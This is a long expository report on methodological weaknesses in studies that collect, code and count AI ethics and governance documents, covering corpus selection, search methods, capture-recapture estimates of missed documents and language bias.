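# Methodological pitfalls in studies that code and count AI governance documents

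## What the studies counted and what they concluded

In AI governance documents, governments, companies, international bodies and civil society groups set out how people should build and use artificial intelligence. These documents include one-page lists of principles, national plans, company policies and laws. Since 2018 researchers have collected dozens, and later hundreds, of them, tagged passages with labels such as "transparency" or "privacy", and counted the tags. Scholars, officials and journalists have used the totals as evidence of what the world agrees on about AI and which concerns the documents neglect.

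The studies use content analysis, which sorts passages of text into defined categories so that researchers can compare or count them. The resulting table is much quicker to read than the documents, but it doesn't show which documents the researchers found, what they took each label to mean, or how consistently they applied it. Coding a single sentence shows some of the decisions involved.

### One sentence, coded

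*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) collected and compared 200 guidelines. One of them, *ARCC: An Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, includes the sentence "Promote algorithmic transparency and algorithmic audit, to achieve understandable and explainable AI systems."

Those 200 guidelines are the study's corpus, the set of documents it analyses. The ARCC framework is soft law, meaning principles, guidelines and declarations that no court enforces, so a developer who ignores the sentence faces no penalty for that alone. Most corpora in this field consist largely of soft law. Several also include national AI strategies, which are government documents that set out goals and planned measures for AI. The corpus of Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), the best known of these studies, contains a discussion paper on India's national strategy and a blog post by the game-software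 company Unity.

A coder reads the ARCC sentence and attaches one or more codes, or category labels, from a codebook, which lists the codes with definitions, examples and rules for applying them. In the categories of Jobin and colleagues, the heading "transparency" covers eight codes, including transparency, explainability and understandability. A coder using these categories would therefore put three words in the sentence ("transparency", "understandable" and "explainable") under the same heading, and the document would be counted once there. The word "audit" is not on any of their lists, so the table does not record it separately, although the same researchers discuss audits in their text as one way to achieve transparency.

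Other codebooks give other results for the same thirteen words. Corrêa and colleagues use a single category called transparency, explainability and auditability, so the sentence again earns one mark, this time with the audit included. Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, treat transparency and explainability as separate topics in a list of 25, and score each topic 0 if it is absent, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantive treatment. There the sentence bears on two scores. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, has one row for transparency, another for explainability and a third for human oversight, control and auditing, and the sentence touches all three. (Hagendorff marked an issue only where a guideline discussed it in at least a paragraph, with an exception for guidelines so short that they contain nothing but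 brief mentions.)

In the final step, researchers count the documents that contain each code rather than individual passages. In a table like that of Jobin and colleagues, a guideline with a whole chapter on transparency adds one to the total, and so does a guideline with two lines on it. A code's prevalence is the share of documents in the corpus that contain it. Schiff and colleagues introduced their three-point scale partly to record the differences in depth that a yes-or-no mark omits.

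### How the genre arose

AI governance documents were rare until the mid-2010s. Jobin and colleagues found that 88 per cent of their 84 documents appeared after 2016. In the larger corpus of Corrêa and colleagues, 129 of 200 documents date from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018 alone, a surge they call the "AI ethics boom". They suggest two possible causes, the spread of deep learning into everyday products and a series of public scandals. The scandals they cite are a 2016 analysis of racial disparities in COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending, and two events from 2018: the first death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving Uber car, and the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which personal data was used for political advertising without people's consent. They consider this explanation plausible but did not test it.

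Google and the software company SAP both published principles in 2018, and the leaders of the G7 countries issued a common vision for AI the same year. Motives for publishing such documents were mixed, and Hagendorff argues that industry guidelines also serve to persuade legislators that companies can govern themselves and that new laws are unnecessary.

The counting studies began as a response to the rapid growth in the number of AI principles documents. Jessica Fjeld, assistant director of the Cyberlaw Clinic at Harvard Law School, recalled that in early 2018 a new set seemed to come up every other day (*Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, Berkman Klein Center, 2020). Fjeld noticed recurring vocabulary but could not tell how similar the texts really were, and wanted a way to measure the similarity. The resulting study, *Principled Artificial Intelligence*,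 compared 36 prominent documents. Dotan's *The Proliferation of AI Ethics Principles* (2021) discusses it alongside four others, including an early study by Yi Zeng, Enmeng Lu and Cunqing Huangfu, who collected 27 proposals and searched them by computer for ten core terms and their synonyms.

Later collections were much larger. In *Mapping AI Ethics*, Gornet, Delarue and colleagues screened 730 documents, kept 436 for a corpus they call MapAIE, and studied it with statistical text analysis instead of hand coding. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology maintains the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), an ongoing collection of laws, rules and other governance texts tagged by theme.

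| Study | Year | Documents | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 2018 | 27 proposals of AI principles from companies, governments, academia and non-profits | Emphasis varies with the issuer: companies mention privacy and security less than others do, governments mention accountability less |
| Hagendorff | 2019 | 21 major guidelines (22 in the published version) | Privacy, accountability and fairness each in 17 of 21 |
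| Jobin and colleagues | 2019 | 84 sets of principles and guidelines | Transparency in 73 of 84; five principles in more than half; none in all |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 2020 | 36 prominent principles documents | Eight themes; fairness and non-discrimination in all 36 |
| Schiff and colleagues | 2021 | 112 documents in English, from 25 countries | Five leading topics across sectors; companies cover fewer topics than governments or NGOs |
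| Corrêa and colleagues | 2024 | 200 guidelines and recommendations from 37 countries | 17 principles, transparency the most cited; 98 per cent of documents are soft law |
| Gornet and colleagues | 2024 | 436 charters and manifestos in English | Three broad vocabularies: technical, regulatory, and business or innovation |
| AGORA | ongoing | over 1,000 laws, rules and other texts by 2026 | An archive for others to search and count, with no single finding |

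The samples grow larger down the table, but the studies are only partly independent of one another. Gornet and colleagues find that 18 of Hagendorff's 21 documents also belong to the corpus of Jobin and colleagues, as do 20 of those that Fjeld's team used. MapAIE includes only documents already listed in an earlier study or inventory. Much of the agreement between the studies therefore comes from reading the same texts.

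The differences in the last column partly reflect what each team was looking for. Schiff and colleagues wanted to find divergence, so they kept 25 topics separate where others had merged them into five or ten. Private-sector documents covered 12 of the 25 topics on average, against 15.5 for NGOs and 16.6 for governments and intergovernmental bodies. Company documents were also much shorter, averaging about 14 pages against 39 for the public sector, and Schiff and colleagues concede that length may explain some of the gap.

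### The count of 84 documents

The most often repeated result comes from Jobin and colleagues, who studied whether a global agreement was emerging on what "ethical AI" means. One researcher read the 84 documents and tagged every relevant passage, which produced 3,457 tags, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped the tags into thirteen ethical categories and merged two of these into others, which left eleven.

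No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73 (87 per cent), justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47 (56 per cent). The other six principles each appeared in fewer than half: beneficence in 41, freedom and autonomy in 34, trust in 28, sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6.

Jobin and colleagues describe a convergence on five leading principles, but warn in the same sentence of their abstract that the documents diverge on how to interpret each principle, why it matters, which issues and actors it concerns, and how to put it into practice. On transparency, for instance, some issuers want companies to disclose source code, while others want them to disclose how they use data, the limitations of a system, or the investments behind it. Data protection offices and non-profits tend to propose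 audits, while companies tend to propose technical solutions. Issuers seldom define responsibility. They variously assign it to developers, designers, institutions or entire industries, and disagree on whether an AI system itself could be held accountable.

Some of the recommendations also conflict. Larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but collecting them may reduce people's control over their own data. The table marks fairness and privacy separately and has no column for the conflict between them. Jobin and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion, writing that the principles appear to converge when counted but that closer reading gives a more complicated picture.

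The warning is also a finding, which the same researchers drew from the same 84 documents. It takes several pages to explain, while the five numbers fit on one line.

### How the counts travelled

Within a year, two of the three researchers behind the 2019 count had brought such figures into policy advice. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020) was a report for the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. It used a new corpus of 116 documents, and the leading principles were in the same order as in 2019: transparency in 101, justice and fairness in 97, non-maleficence in 84, responsibility in 79 and privacy in 74.

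The second count extends the first, so it is not an independent check on it. Ienca and Vayena used the earlier list of 84 as one of four starting collections and sorted the documents they found into the same eleven categories, but they changed the inclusion criteria to leave out legislation and anything issued by intergovernmental bodies.

They drew a new kind of conclusion from the totals, that the convergence around the five principles reveals five priority areas for oversight and possible intervention by authorities with binding powers. They thus used how often voluntary documents mention a theme to argue where legislators should act first. This assumes that what organisations choose to write about voluntarily is a good guide to what the law should require of them. That may not hold, since companies may prefer to write about problems they already know how to fix. Hagendorff noticed that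 the most frequently mentioned issues are those for which technical fixes exist or look feasible.

Ienca and Vayena themselves give reasons for caution. They advise legislators to settle what the principles mean before turning them into rules, and they expect public disagreement over any binding version. They call for scrutiny of sustainability, dignity and solidarity so that hard law does not repeat the gaps in soft law. They also warn that private self-regulation may serve to stave off legislation. Most of the report's advice lies outside its five priority areas.

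Press coverage varied in how well it preserved the studies' qualifications. Science Business' *Who should write the rules for AI?* (2019) reported wide agreement on five general ideas but little on how to carry them out, and led with the absence of poorer countries from the debate. In it, Ienca called the study an attempt to synthesise existing work and complained that many people were eager to jump to conclusions about what the principles should be. Other outlets were less careful. VentureBeat's *Meta-analysis shows AI ethics principles emphasize human rights* said Fjeld's team aimed to distil the many documents into a set of generally agreed principles. Lab Manager covered the study by Corrêa and colleagues under the headline *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*, using text supplied by Cell Press, which publishes the journal where the study appeared.

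The word "consensus" appears in the studies themselves, not only in journalists' accounts of them. Fjeld's study is subtitled *Mapping Consensus in Ethical and Rights-Based Approaches to Principles for AI*. Schiff and colleagues warn that a focus on consensus can hide disagreement, but they also write that their own data lend credence to an emerging global consensus on five topics. Corrêa and colleagues set out to determine whether a consensus exists and recommend that future regulation incorporate the areas of agreement they found, though they also remark that ethical principles are hard to make universal.

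Figures can change when one paper cites another. Hagendorff's preprint reports privacy, accountability and fairness in 17 of 21 guidelines and transparency in 15. For the published version, which covers 22 guidelines, Dotan gives 82 per cent for privacy and fairness, 77 for accountability and 73 for transparency. Corrêa and colleagues cite the same study with 77 per cent for accountability, privacy and justice and 68 for transparency, which matches the preprint's counts divided by 22. The five-point differences are not substantive here, but a reader who sees only the percentages cannot detect the discrepancy.

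### Four inferences

Drawing a conclusion about the world from such a table requires four inferences, and a study can justify one well and another poorly.

Generalising from a corpus to all AI governance documents assumes that the documents researchers found resemble the ones they missed. Jobin and colleagues included documents in five European languages, and African and South American countries are represented in their corpus only through international organisations. In the corpus of Corrêa and colleagues, 5.5 per cent of the documents come from China and 0.5 per cent from India. The researchers find these shares hard to reconcile with the two countries' importance in AI, and they suspect that lively debates exist in places and formats their search did not reach.

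Coding a document requires a judgement about what its words mean. Jobin and colleagues' heading "justice and fairness" covers bias and equality, but also accessibility, reversibility and legal redress, so the 68 documents under it do not necessarily share a single concern. Automatic methods do not remove the problem. Gornet and colleagues report that the word "privacy" occurs in 305 of their 436 documents, but only 106 fall under the privacy theme when they filter the corpus by the keywords of the 2019 study.

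Inferring agreement from counts assumes that organisations whose documents share a code want the same thing. Corrêa and colleagues present the ARCC passage alongside one from *A practical guide to Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, and both fall under their transparency category. The ARCC text calls for audits and for users' right to know. The practical guide mentions neither, so an organisation could follow it in full without allowing outside audits. It asks that people be able to inspect a model's workings and that explanations suit their audience, from regulators to end consumers.

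The inference that goes furthest beyond the evidence is from what organisations publish to what they do, because carrying out a guideline takes budgets, staff, rules, tests and enforcement. Hagendorff asks whether ethics guidelines influence decisions in AI development and answers "No, most often not", but on theoretical grounds and without measuring what developers did. Schiff and colleagues considered coding whether each organisation had proposed a way to monitor or evaluate its own principles, but dropped the idea because such proposals were largely absent from the documents or too vague to code reliably.

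## Choosing and finding the documents

Before coding, researchers have to decide which documents qualify and where to look for them. The inclusion rule states the criteria a document must meet to enter the corpus. The sampling frame is the set of lists, databases and searches from which researchers draw the corpus, so a document outside it is left out even if it meets the criteria. Most studies publish their inclusion rule, but the sampling frame is often harder to reconstruct, and the choice of frame can affect the totals as much as the rule does.

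### Three inclusion rules

Jobin and colleagues included a document if an institution had issued it, if its title or description referred to AI (or to a near equivalent such as machine learning or algorithms), and if it took a normative stance by recommending a course of action on moral grounds. Prescriptive wording such as "should" and "must" was enough to meet the last criterion, even if the document wasn't labelled a set of principles. They excluded legislation, official standards, books, journalism, academic articles and anything by an individual author. From long reports they coded only the relevant part, such as the section of the UK House of Lords' report on AI that proposes an AI code.

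This rule suits a study of what institutions recommend when they set out to write ethical guidance. It can't show what the law requires, because it excludes laws. It also can't show how common a concern is among organisations in general. The 87 per cent for transparency is a share of guidelines, so it leaves out companies that build AI but have never published one.

Even a detailed rule leaves judgement calls. The rule excludes blog articles, yet Unity's blog post is in the corpus. Presumably the researchers treated it as an institutional declaration published on a blog. That is a sensible reading, but another team could have excluded the post under the same rule.

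Gornet and colleagues wanted texts similar enough for a statistical comparison of their vocabulary. For MapAIE they kept documents that were free to read, in English, in final form, about both AI and its ethics, and prescriptive but not binding. They used only documents already on someone's list, which makes sense because they wanted to test earlier findings with quantitative methods. Their corpus can show whether the patterns that earlier researchers reported also appear in the word statistics, but not what those researchers overlooked. Because it contains no binding texts, it also can't be used to compare charters with laws.

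AGORA, the Georgetown archive, includes laws, regulations, standards and similar texts that "directly and substantively" address the development, deployment or use of AI, according to *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024). The words "artificial intelligence" don't have to appear, so rules on self-driving vehicles or synthetic media can qualify. A passing mention of AI isn't enough, and neither is a mention in a passage without legal effect, such as the congressional findings at the start of a bill.

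Because of the word "directly", AGORA excludes most general law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bears on discrimination by software as well as by people, but it predates modern machine learning and isn't in AGORA. A federal regulation that applied the Act to racially discriminatory AI would be included. Arnold and colleagues explain that the set of general laws that might affect AI is potentially unbounded, and that people would dispute which ones belong. AGORA is therefore suited to studying how lawmakers have responded to AI in particular, but it is a poor guide to whether the law already covers a given harm.

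### How the rule shapes the finding

Leaving out general laws can affect a study's results, as *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) shows. It covers the 684 US federal documents in AGORA whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. It compares how often these documents mention each of 14 economic sectors with 272 experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector is to 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave finance and insurance the highest median rating, "extremely vulnerable", for 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 of the documents mention the sector. Among documents that deal with fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, one in five mentions it.

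The researchers measured the mismatch by rescaling each expert rating to run from 0 to 1 and subtracting the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. A sector with the top rating that appears in 20 per cent of those documents would score 0.8. The researchers then combined each sector's 24 scores, and in another version also accounted for how detailed the documents were. Finance and health care had the widest gaps.

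But finance and health care are also among the most heavily regulated sectors, and the number that the researchers subtract doesn't include general regulation. A sector with decades of older rules can therefore look as exposed as a sector with none. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their findings don't show inadequate governance. They still think the gaps deserve attention, because AI may bring risks that general rules don't fully address, such as opaque decision-making in finance. They may well be right, but counting AI-specific documents can't show whether they are. That would require reading the financial and medical rules to check which of the 24 risks they already cover.

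The way AGORA's staff divide documents also affects the counts. The annual National Defense Authorization Act is a huge law, mostly unrelated to AI, and the staff enter its scattered AI provisions as separate documents. One defence law can therefore add several entries to the 415 that mention national security, the most frequently mentioned sector in the study. Secrecy lowers that count, because classified security documents can't enter a public archive. The researchers point out that a narrow provision counts as much as a major executive order.

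AGORA's inclusion rule has no national limit, but its coverage is mostly American. When the archive launched in July 2024, 140 of its 168 fully annotated documents were US federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. *Documentation*, published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the Georgetown group that runs the archive, distinguishes the documents that qualify from those the staff try to collect. The staff aim to include all federal laws and regulations since 2020 that meet the rule, enacted or proposed, and all executive orders. They collect documents from US states and other countries ad hoc, and warn that this part is not necessarily comprehensive or representative. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that used a language model to classify about 1,000 AGORA documents by risk, gives the same warning about its own charts. A low count for a risk in these charts may be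 informative about US federal policy, but it is almost no evidence about policy in Brazil or Kenya.

A rule for choosing documents can even decide the answer to a question, such as how much AI governance is legally binding. In the corpus of Corrêa and colleagues, 98 per cent of the documents are soft law. *Governance Gaps* (2025), from the Brazilian think tank the Igarapé Institute, describes the institute's database of 734 policy instruments from 78 countries and regional organisations. Government programmes, recommendations and voluntary commitments, which the institute treats as non-binding, make up 80 per cent of it, and only 24 entries are laws or binding agreements. In AGORA, by contrast, the MIT AI Risk Initiative classed the overwhelming majority of documents as hard law, although that label also covers bills that never passed. None of these shares is a sound estimate of the worldwide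 mix. Corrêa's team searched for guidelines, while AGORA's staff regularly check the official records of US legislation and regulation.

Some researchers skip the broad search and pick documents by hand. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) chose five frameworks for their maturity, global influence and variety of approach: the EU's AI Act, a US executive order, China's interim measures on generative AI, and bills from Canada and Brazil. It excluded places with only non-binding principles. It also judged documents by content, not title, which matters because the UK government has used the phrase "AI regulation" for an approach with no binding requirements. The US order isn't a conventional regulation, but the paper included it because it obliged developers of large models to report the computing power they used. Five well-chosen texts can show how regulatory designs differ, including details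 that a yes-or-no table would lose, but not how common any design is. The criterion of influence also favours places that already get attention.

### One search, step by step

Scholarly databases don't list company principles or ministry reports, so Jobin and colleagues had no catalogue to work from. They combined several search methods under a protocol they had tested beforehand, and reported how many documents each method found.

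The team began with four web pages of links compiled by others. One was a list of resources by Paula Boddington, who has written a book on codes of ethics for AI, and another was a round-up on Alan Winfield's blog about robot ethics. The other two, on national AI strategies and policy resources, came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The pages led to 68 sources, of which 30 met the inclusion rule. Removing duplicates left 27 documents.

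Next they searched Google for six English phrases, including "AI principles" and "ethical artificial intelligence". They first logged out of their accounts and cleared their cookies to reduce the influence of their own browsing on the results. They followed every link in the first thirty results for each phrase, 180 in all, and found ten new documents directly and three more through articles that mentioned them. They then continued to the two-hundredth result for each phrase, another 1,020 links, and found 15 more. The later results produced about one new document for every 68 links, against one for every 14 in the first thirty results, but they produced more documents in total.

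The researchers then followed the references in the documents they had, a technique known as citation chaining, which added 17. They kept watching for new publications while analysing the texts, and by 23 April 2019 had added the last 12. The total is 27 + 13 + 15 + 17 + 12 = 84.

The closing date affected which documents were counted. The corpus includes the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission's expert group published on 8 April 2019, two weeks before the closing date, but not the AI principles that the OECD adopted in May 2019.

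The team recorded in a supplementary table how they found each document. Sorting that table by issuer shows that the search method strongly affected the mix of issuers. Of the 27 documents from the link collections, 12 came from government bodies and none from a company. The team found all 19 company documents later, 13 through Google, three through citations and three through the final monitoring. OpenAI's charter did come from a link collection, but the researchers classed OpenAI as a non-profit. Two of the four link collections dealt with national strategies and public policy, which probably explains the pattern. If the team had stopped at the link collections, they would have described companies as having published nothing on AI ethics.

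Jobin and colleagues' search is careful by the standards of the field, and it is one of the few that an outsider can examine this closely. Nobody can repeat it exactly, because Google's results change, and they concede that retrieving governance documents is less replicable than a database search. Their six search phrases were all in English, and they mention a possible bias towards English results.

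### Lists made from earlier lists

Organisations that write AI guidelines refer to other organisations they know about, so citation chaining can miss guidelines from outside that group. Jobin and colleagues followed references until they found no new documents. That is a good stopping rule, but it shows only that they had found every document the references led to. If none of their documents cited a guideline from Ghana or Peru, following references for longer wouldn't have led them to one.

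A study that starts from another study's corpus also misses whatever that corpus missed, unless the new team searches independently. Each new list is longer and looks more complete, but the gap remains. Ienca and Vayena's reuse of the 2019 list is a mild case, because they searched elsewhere as well. Gornet's team went further. They report that they knew of other documents but left them out because no previous study had considered them.

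The overlap table, which counts the documents shared by each pair of collections, shows where MapAIE's contents came from. It covers eight earlier studies and reports and four inventories. The largest inventory, the Council of Europe's, holds 595 documents, of which 360 are in MapAIE. Those 360 make up 83 per cent of MapAIE's 436 documents, and the other 76 come solely from the other collections. Of the 24 documents listed under Winfield's blog, 18 are also in the corpus for the 2019 count by Jobin's team, which used an earlier round-up on the same blog as one of its four starting points.

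A document that appears on many lists may be important, or it may have got onto an early list that everybody else used. Its presence on many lists is therefore weak evidence that many people independently thought it important. Gornet and colleagues recognise that they inherited bias from earlier reviews. They collected information on where the documents came from but rightly declined to draw conclusions from it.

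From this pool of candidates they removed documents in four steps:

| Test | Documents remaining | Removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Any earlier study or inventory lists it | 730 | |
| The team could access it | 677 | 53 |
| It is in English and in final form | 608 | 69 |
| It discusses AI and AI ethics | 510 | 98 |
| It is prescriptive and not binding | 436 | 74 |

Two in five candidate documents did not make it into the corpus. The last two tests follow from the research question, though the language test also harms the geographical balance. The first loss, of 53 documents, is the least visible because the team never saw the contents or couldn't process them. These were documents that it couldn't find, documents behind a paywall and documents spread over several web pages, which its software couldn't collect automatically. If the 53 had passed the later tests at the same rate as the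 other candidates, about 34 of them would have belonged in the corpus. The true number could differ, since organisations that close, redesign their websites or charge for access are not a random selection.

### Estimating what the searches missed

The overlap table also allows a rough estimate of how many documents nobody found. The estimate is this report's own, not Gornet and colleagues'.

The table by Gornet's team lists 83 documents for Jobin's team and 37 for Fjeld's team, each differing by one from the published figure. The two lists share 20 documents, a fifth of the 100 different documents they contain together. The table also lists 83 documents for Zeng's team. The 2018 paper covered 27, so Gornet's team presumably used a later and larger version. Zeng's list shares 32 documents with Jobin's, about a quarter of the 134 different documents in the two combined.

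When two teams search the same field and find mostly different documents, there are probably many that neither found. Ecologists use this reasoning, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later take a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake.

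In the same way, 20 of the 37 documents on the list from Fjeld's team, or 54 per cent, are also on the list from Jobin's team. If Fjeld's documents were a random draw from everything in existence, Jobin's 83 would be about 54 per cent of the total, and the total would be about 154. The general formula is

estimated total = (size of first list × size of second list) ÷ number on both lists.

Applying it to Jobin's 83 documents and three other lists in the table gives three different answers:

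| Second list | Its size | Shared with Jobin's 83 | Different documents in both lists together | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff | 21 | 18 | 86 | 97 |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 37 | 20 | 100 | 154 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 83 | 32 | 134 | 215 |

The estimate of 97 can't be right, because the lists from Jobin's and Fjeld's teams together contain 100 different documents. The other two estimates also look low compared with MapAIE's 436, though part of the difference comes from documents published after 2019 and from MapAIE's inclusion rule.

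The formula gives too low a total because it assumes that the two teams searched independently, whereas teams in this field consult the same inventories and follow the same references. Shared sources increase the number of documents that appear on both lists, and the formula divides by that number. Suppose eight of the 20 documents common to Jobin's and Fjeld's lists were on both only because the two teams had used the same inventory. Independent searches would then have shared 12 documents, and the estimate would rise from 154 to 256. Nobody knows the real number of such cases, so there is no obvious way to correct for them.

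Fame increases the overlap between lists, just as a shared source does. Any team that searches for AI principles will find Google's, but every team may miss a small charity's statement. Hagendorff selected major guidelines and Fjeld's team selected prominent ones, so both drew on the documents that other teams were most likely to find. This probably explains why Hagendorff's list, the shortest and most selective, produces the lowest estimate.

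Capture-recapture also assumes that the same documents exist at the time of both searches. AI guidelines were appearing quickly in 2018 and 2019. A document published after Jobin's team stopped searching in April 2019 could not be on their list, but a later search could find it. If new documents appear and none disappear, the formula estimates at best the number that existed at the later date. If some also disappear, for example when an organisation takes down a page, the estimate is too high for both dates. Shared sources make the estimate too low, but the two errors don't reliably cancel out.

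When the lists have different inclusion rules, the calculation covers only the kind of document that both teams would have accepted. It can still show that a search was incomplete, even one described as exhaustive. But it can't show how many documents are missing or what they contain, and a study of prevalence would need to know their contents.

### Making the selection checkable

No team can collect every document, but researchers can show readers what they left out. They can start by stating the sampling frame as precisely as the inclusion rule, including the lists, search phrases, languages and dates they used. AGORA's documentation does this well. Readers can tell from it that a 2023 federal statute's absence from the dataset is probably meaningful, while a state law may be missing only because nobody had added it yet.

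Archived copies protect a corpus against disappearing pages and silent edits, and let a later team check what the coders read. AGORA's staff store the text of most documents with its source and retrieval date, and they caution that these copies may differ from the official versions. Government texts are easier to store this way than company pages. Gornet and colleagues decided that intellectual property rules prevented them from publishing the texts they had collected, so they released software that downloads the texts again. They acknowledge that it will fail for any page that has since disappeared. Researchers in that position can at least keep a private archive and publish the date of each download, or ask a public web archive to save each page.

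A dated cut-off lets readers see which documents could not have been included. Ideally the dataset is dated as well. The Emerging Technology Observatory publishes its *AGORA Dataset* (2026) in numbered releases, and version 1.30.0 appeared on 16 June 2026 with a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The MIT AI Risk Initiative likewise says that its charts use a snapshot from 23 March 2026. Without such a date, two people can search "the AGORA dataset" a few months apart and correctly report different totals.

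Counts for the most recent period can be too low because inventories take time to add new documents. In the Igarapé Institute's database, the number of new instruments falls from 98 in 2023 to 77 in 2024. The institute suggests that outdated source databases may explain the drop, so it is not clear evidence of a loss of interest in governing AI. One remedy is to end the analysis about a year before the collection date, so that inventories have had time to add the documents being counted.

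Two people should screen each candidate independently. This matters more for screening than for coding, because someone rereading the corpus can notice a wrong code but not a wrongly excluded document. Double screening takes a lot of work, and few teams do it in full. Arnold and colleagues had one person decide whether each document belonged in AGORA, encouraged that person to consult others on hard cases, and hoped to introduce double screening if they found the capacity. Two people did check the coding afterwards. In Gornet's team, one person judged each candidate, and others then judged a tenth of them again without seeing the first decision, with high agreement. The team also published a list of every candidate, including those it excluded, which takes almost no effort and lets outsiders dispute exclusions.

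Researchers should report results by country and type of issuer as well as for the whole corpus, because the overall figure depends on the mix of documents. Suppose that 90 per cent of government documents and 50 per cent of company documents mention some principle. The overall prevalence is 70 per cent in a corpus with equal numbers of each, but 82 per cent in one with four government documents for every company document. Using a link collection that contains more government documents can therefore raise the figure even if no organisation has changed its view. The separate figures for governments and companies would be the same in both corpora. Several documents from one issuer can distort a total in a similar way.

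The main weakness of breakdowns is that the groups can be very small. The Igarapé Institute reports 300 per cent growth in Sub-Saharan Africa between 2015–2019 and 2020–2024, a rise from three instruments to 12. Finding one new inventory could produce such a rise even if African governments had not changed what they were doing. Printing the counts next to the percentages lets readers see how small the groups are and check the arithmetic. The institute puts the share of Europe and Central Asia at 43 per cent of its database, but its table shows 299 of 734 instruments, which is 41 per cent.

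## Documents in other languages

A study can miss a document because the researchers didn't search in its language, their inclusion rule didn't accept that language, or nobody on the team could read it. Studies often cover all three with one remark about language limitations, although some take much more work to fix than others. A team can search in Spanish with a few translated phrases, but it needs someone who reads Spanish well to code the documents it finds.

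### Searching, accepting and reading

Jobin and colleagues accepted documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, but typed only English phrases into Google. Two of the 84 documents in their table have titles in another language, and the Google search found neither. The team reached the French one, on research ethics in robotics, through a reference in another document, and the Italian one, on AI in public services, through a link collection. Accepting four extra languages made little difference because the team hardly searched for documents in them. Repeating the Google search in one more language would have meant following up to 1,200 more links, or 180 if the team had stopped at the first thirty results for each phrase.

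Corrêa and colleagues, most of whom worked in Brazil, accepted documents in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. (Their paper gives the number of languages as four before naming these five, and elsewhere puts the number in the sample at six. Their later summary gives five.) However, the search phrases they list are all in English, and the larger of their two starting inventories, from the organisation AlgorithmWatch, contained no documents from Latin America. The team could read Spanish and Portuguese, but its sources contained little Latin American material.

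Schiff and colleagues included documents only if they were in English or had a translation that they considered good enough, "because of our own language limitations". This condition is hard to apply because people who can't read the original can judge how well a translation reads but not whether it is accurate.

For MapAIE, Gornet and colleagues required documents to be final and in English. They tested both conditions in one step, which removed 69 candidates, so the total doesn't show how many failed because of their language. Two of the four Japanese documents in Jobin's corpus would fail this step on their titles alone, one because its title includes the words "unofficial translation" and the other because its title begins with "Draft". Only the first would be excluded because of language. The figure of 69 is also a poor guide to how many documents exist in other languages, because the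 candidates came from earlier lists, some of which relied on English searches.

| Study | How the team searched | Languages it accepted | Languages it read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | Six English phrases, link collections, references | English, German, French, Italian, Greek | Presumably all five, since one researcher tagged every text |
| Schiff and colleagues | Web searches, references, existing collections | English, or any language with an adequate translation | English |
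| Corrêa and colleagues | English phrases, two inventories | English, Portuguese, French, German, Spanish | The same five, shared among ten researchers |
| Gornet and colleagues | Earlier lists only | English, including official translations | English |

### Overlooked or never written?

No African or South American country has a document of its own in Jobin's corpus. South America, Africa and Oceania together supply less than 4.5 per cent of the 200 documents in Corrêa's. Either organisations in these regions published little, or the searches missed what they published. Jobin and colleagues read the gap as a sign that richer countries were shaping the debate more than others. Corrêa and colleagues, with similar numbers, think it would be wrong to conclude that the absent countries pay no attention. Telling which explanation is right requires evidence from outside the corpora.

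The table in Jobin's 2019 study lists no documents from China, though Tencent had published its ARCC framework in 2018 and a Chinese standards institute had issued a white paper on AI standardisation the same year. Fjeld's team accepted documents in Chinese as well as English, French, German and Spanish, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), and its much smaller corpus of 36 documents includes the white paper. Jobin's rule excluded any text that existed only in Chinese, which probably explains part of the difference.

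The African case is less clear because many African governments publish in English, French or Portuguese, so language can be only part of the explanation. The type of document seems to matter more. Corrêa and colleagues cite a review by Kiemde and Kora, who found that 17 of the African Union's 55 members had data protection laws and that Mauritius had produced the continent's first AI strategy. Corrêa's team concludes that African work on AI ethics exists, but not in the format the team had searched for. However, the Igarapé Institute's database has only three policy instruments from Sub-Saharan Africa for 2015–2019, which suggests that few formal documents existed when Jobin's team was searching, though the institute may have missed some too.

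AlgorithmWatch's inventory listed no documents from Latin America, while Corrêa and colleagues found seven, three of them from Brazil. Some may be newer than the inventory, but the difference shows that a region's absence from one list is weak evidence that it has no documents. The region has since become much more active. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes the Santiago Declaration on AI ethics of October 2023, bills in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico, and a law in Peru. All of these came too late for the 2019 count, and a study restricted to guidelines would still leave out the bills and the law.

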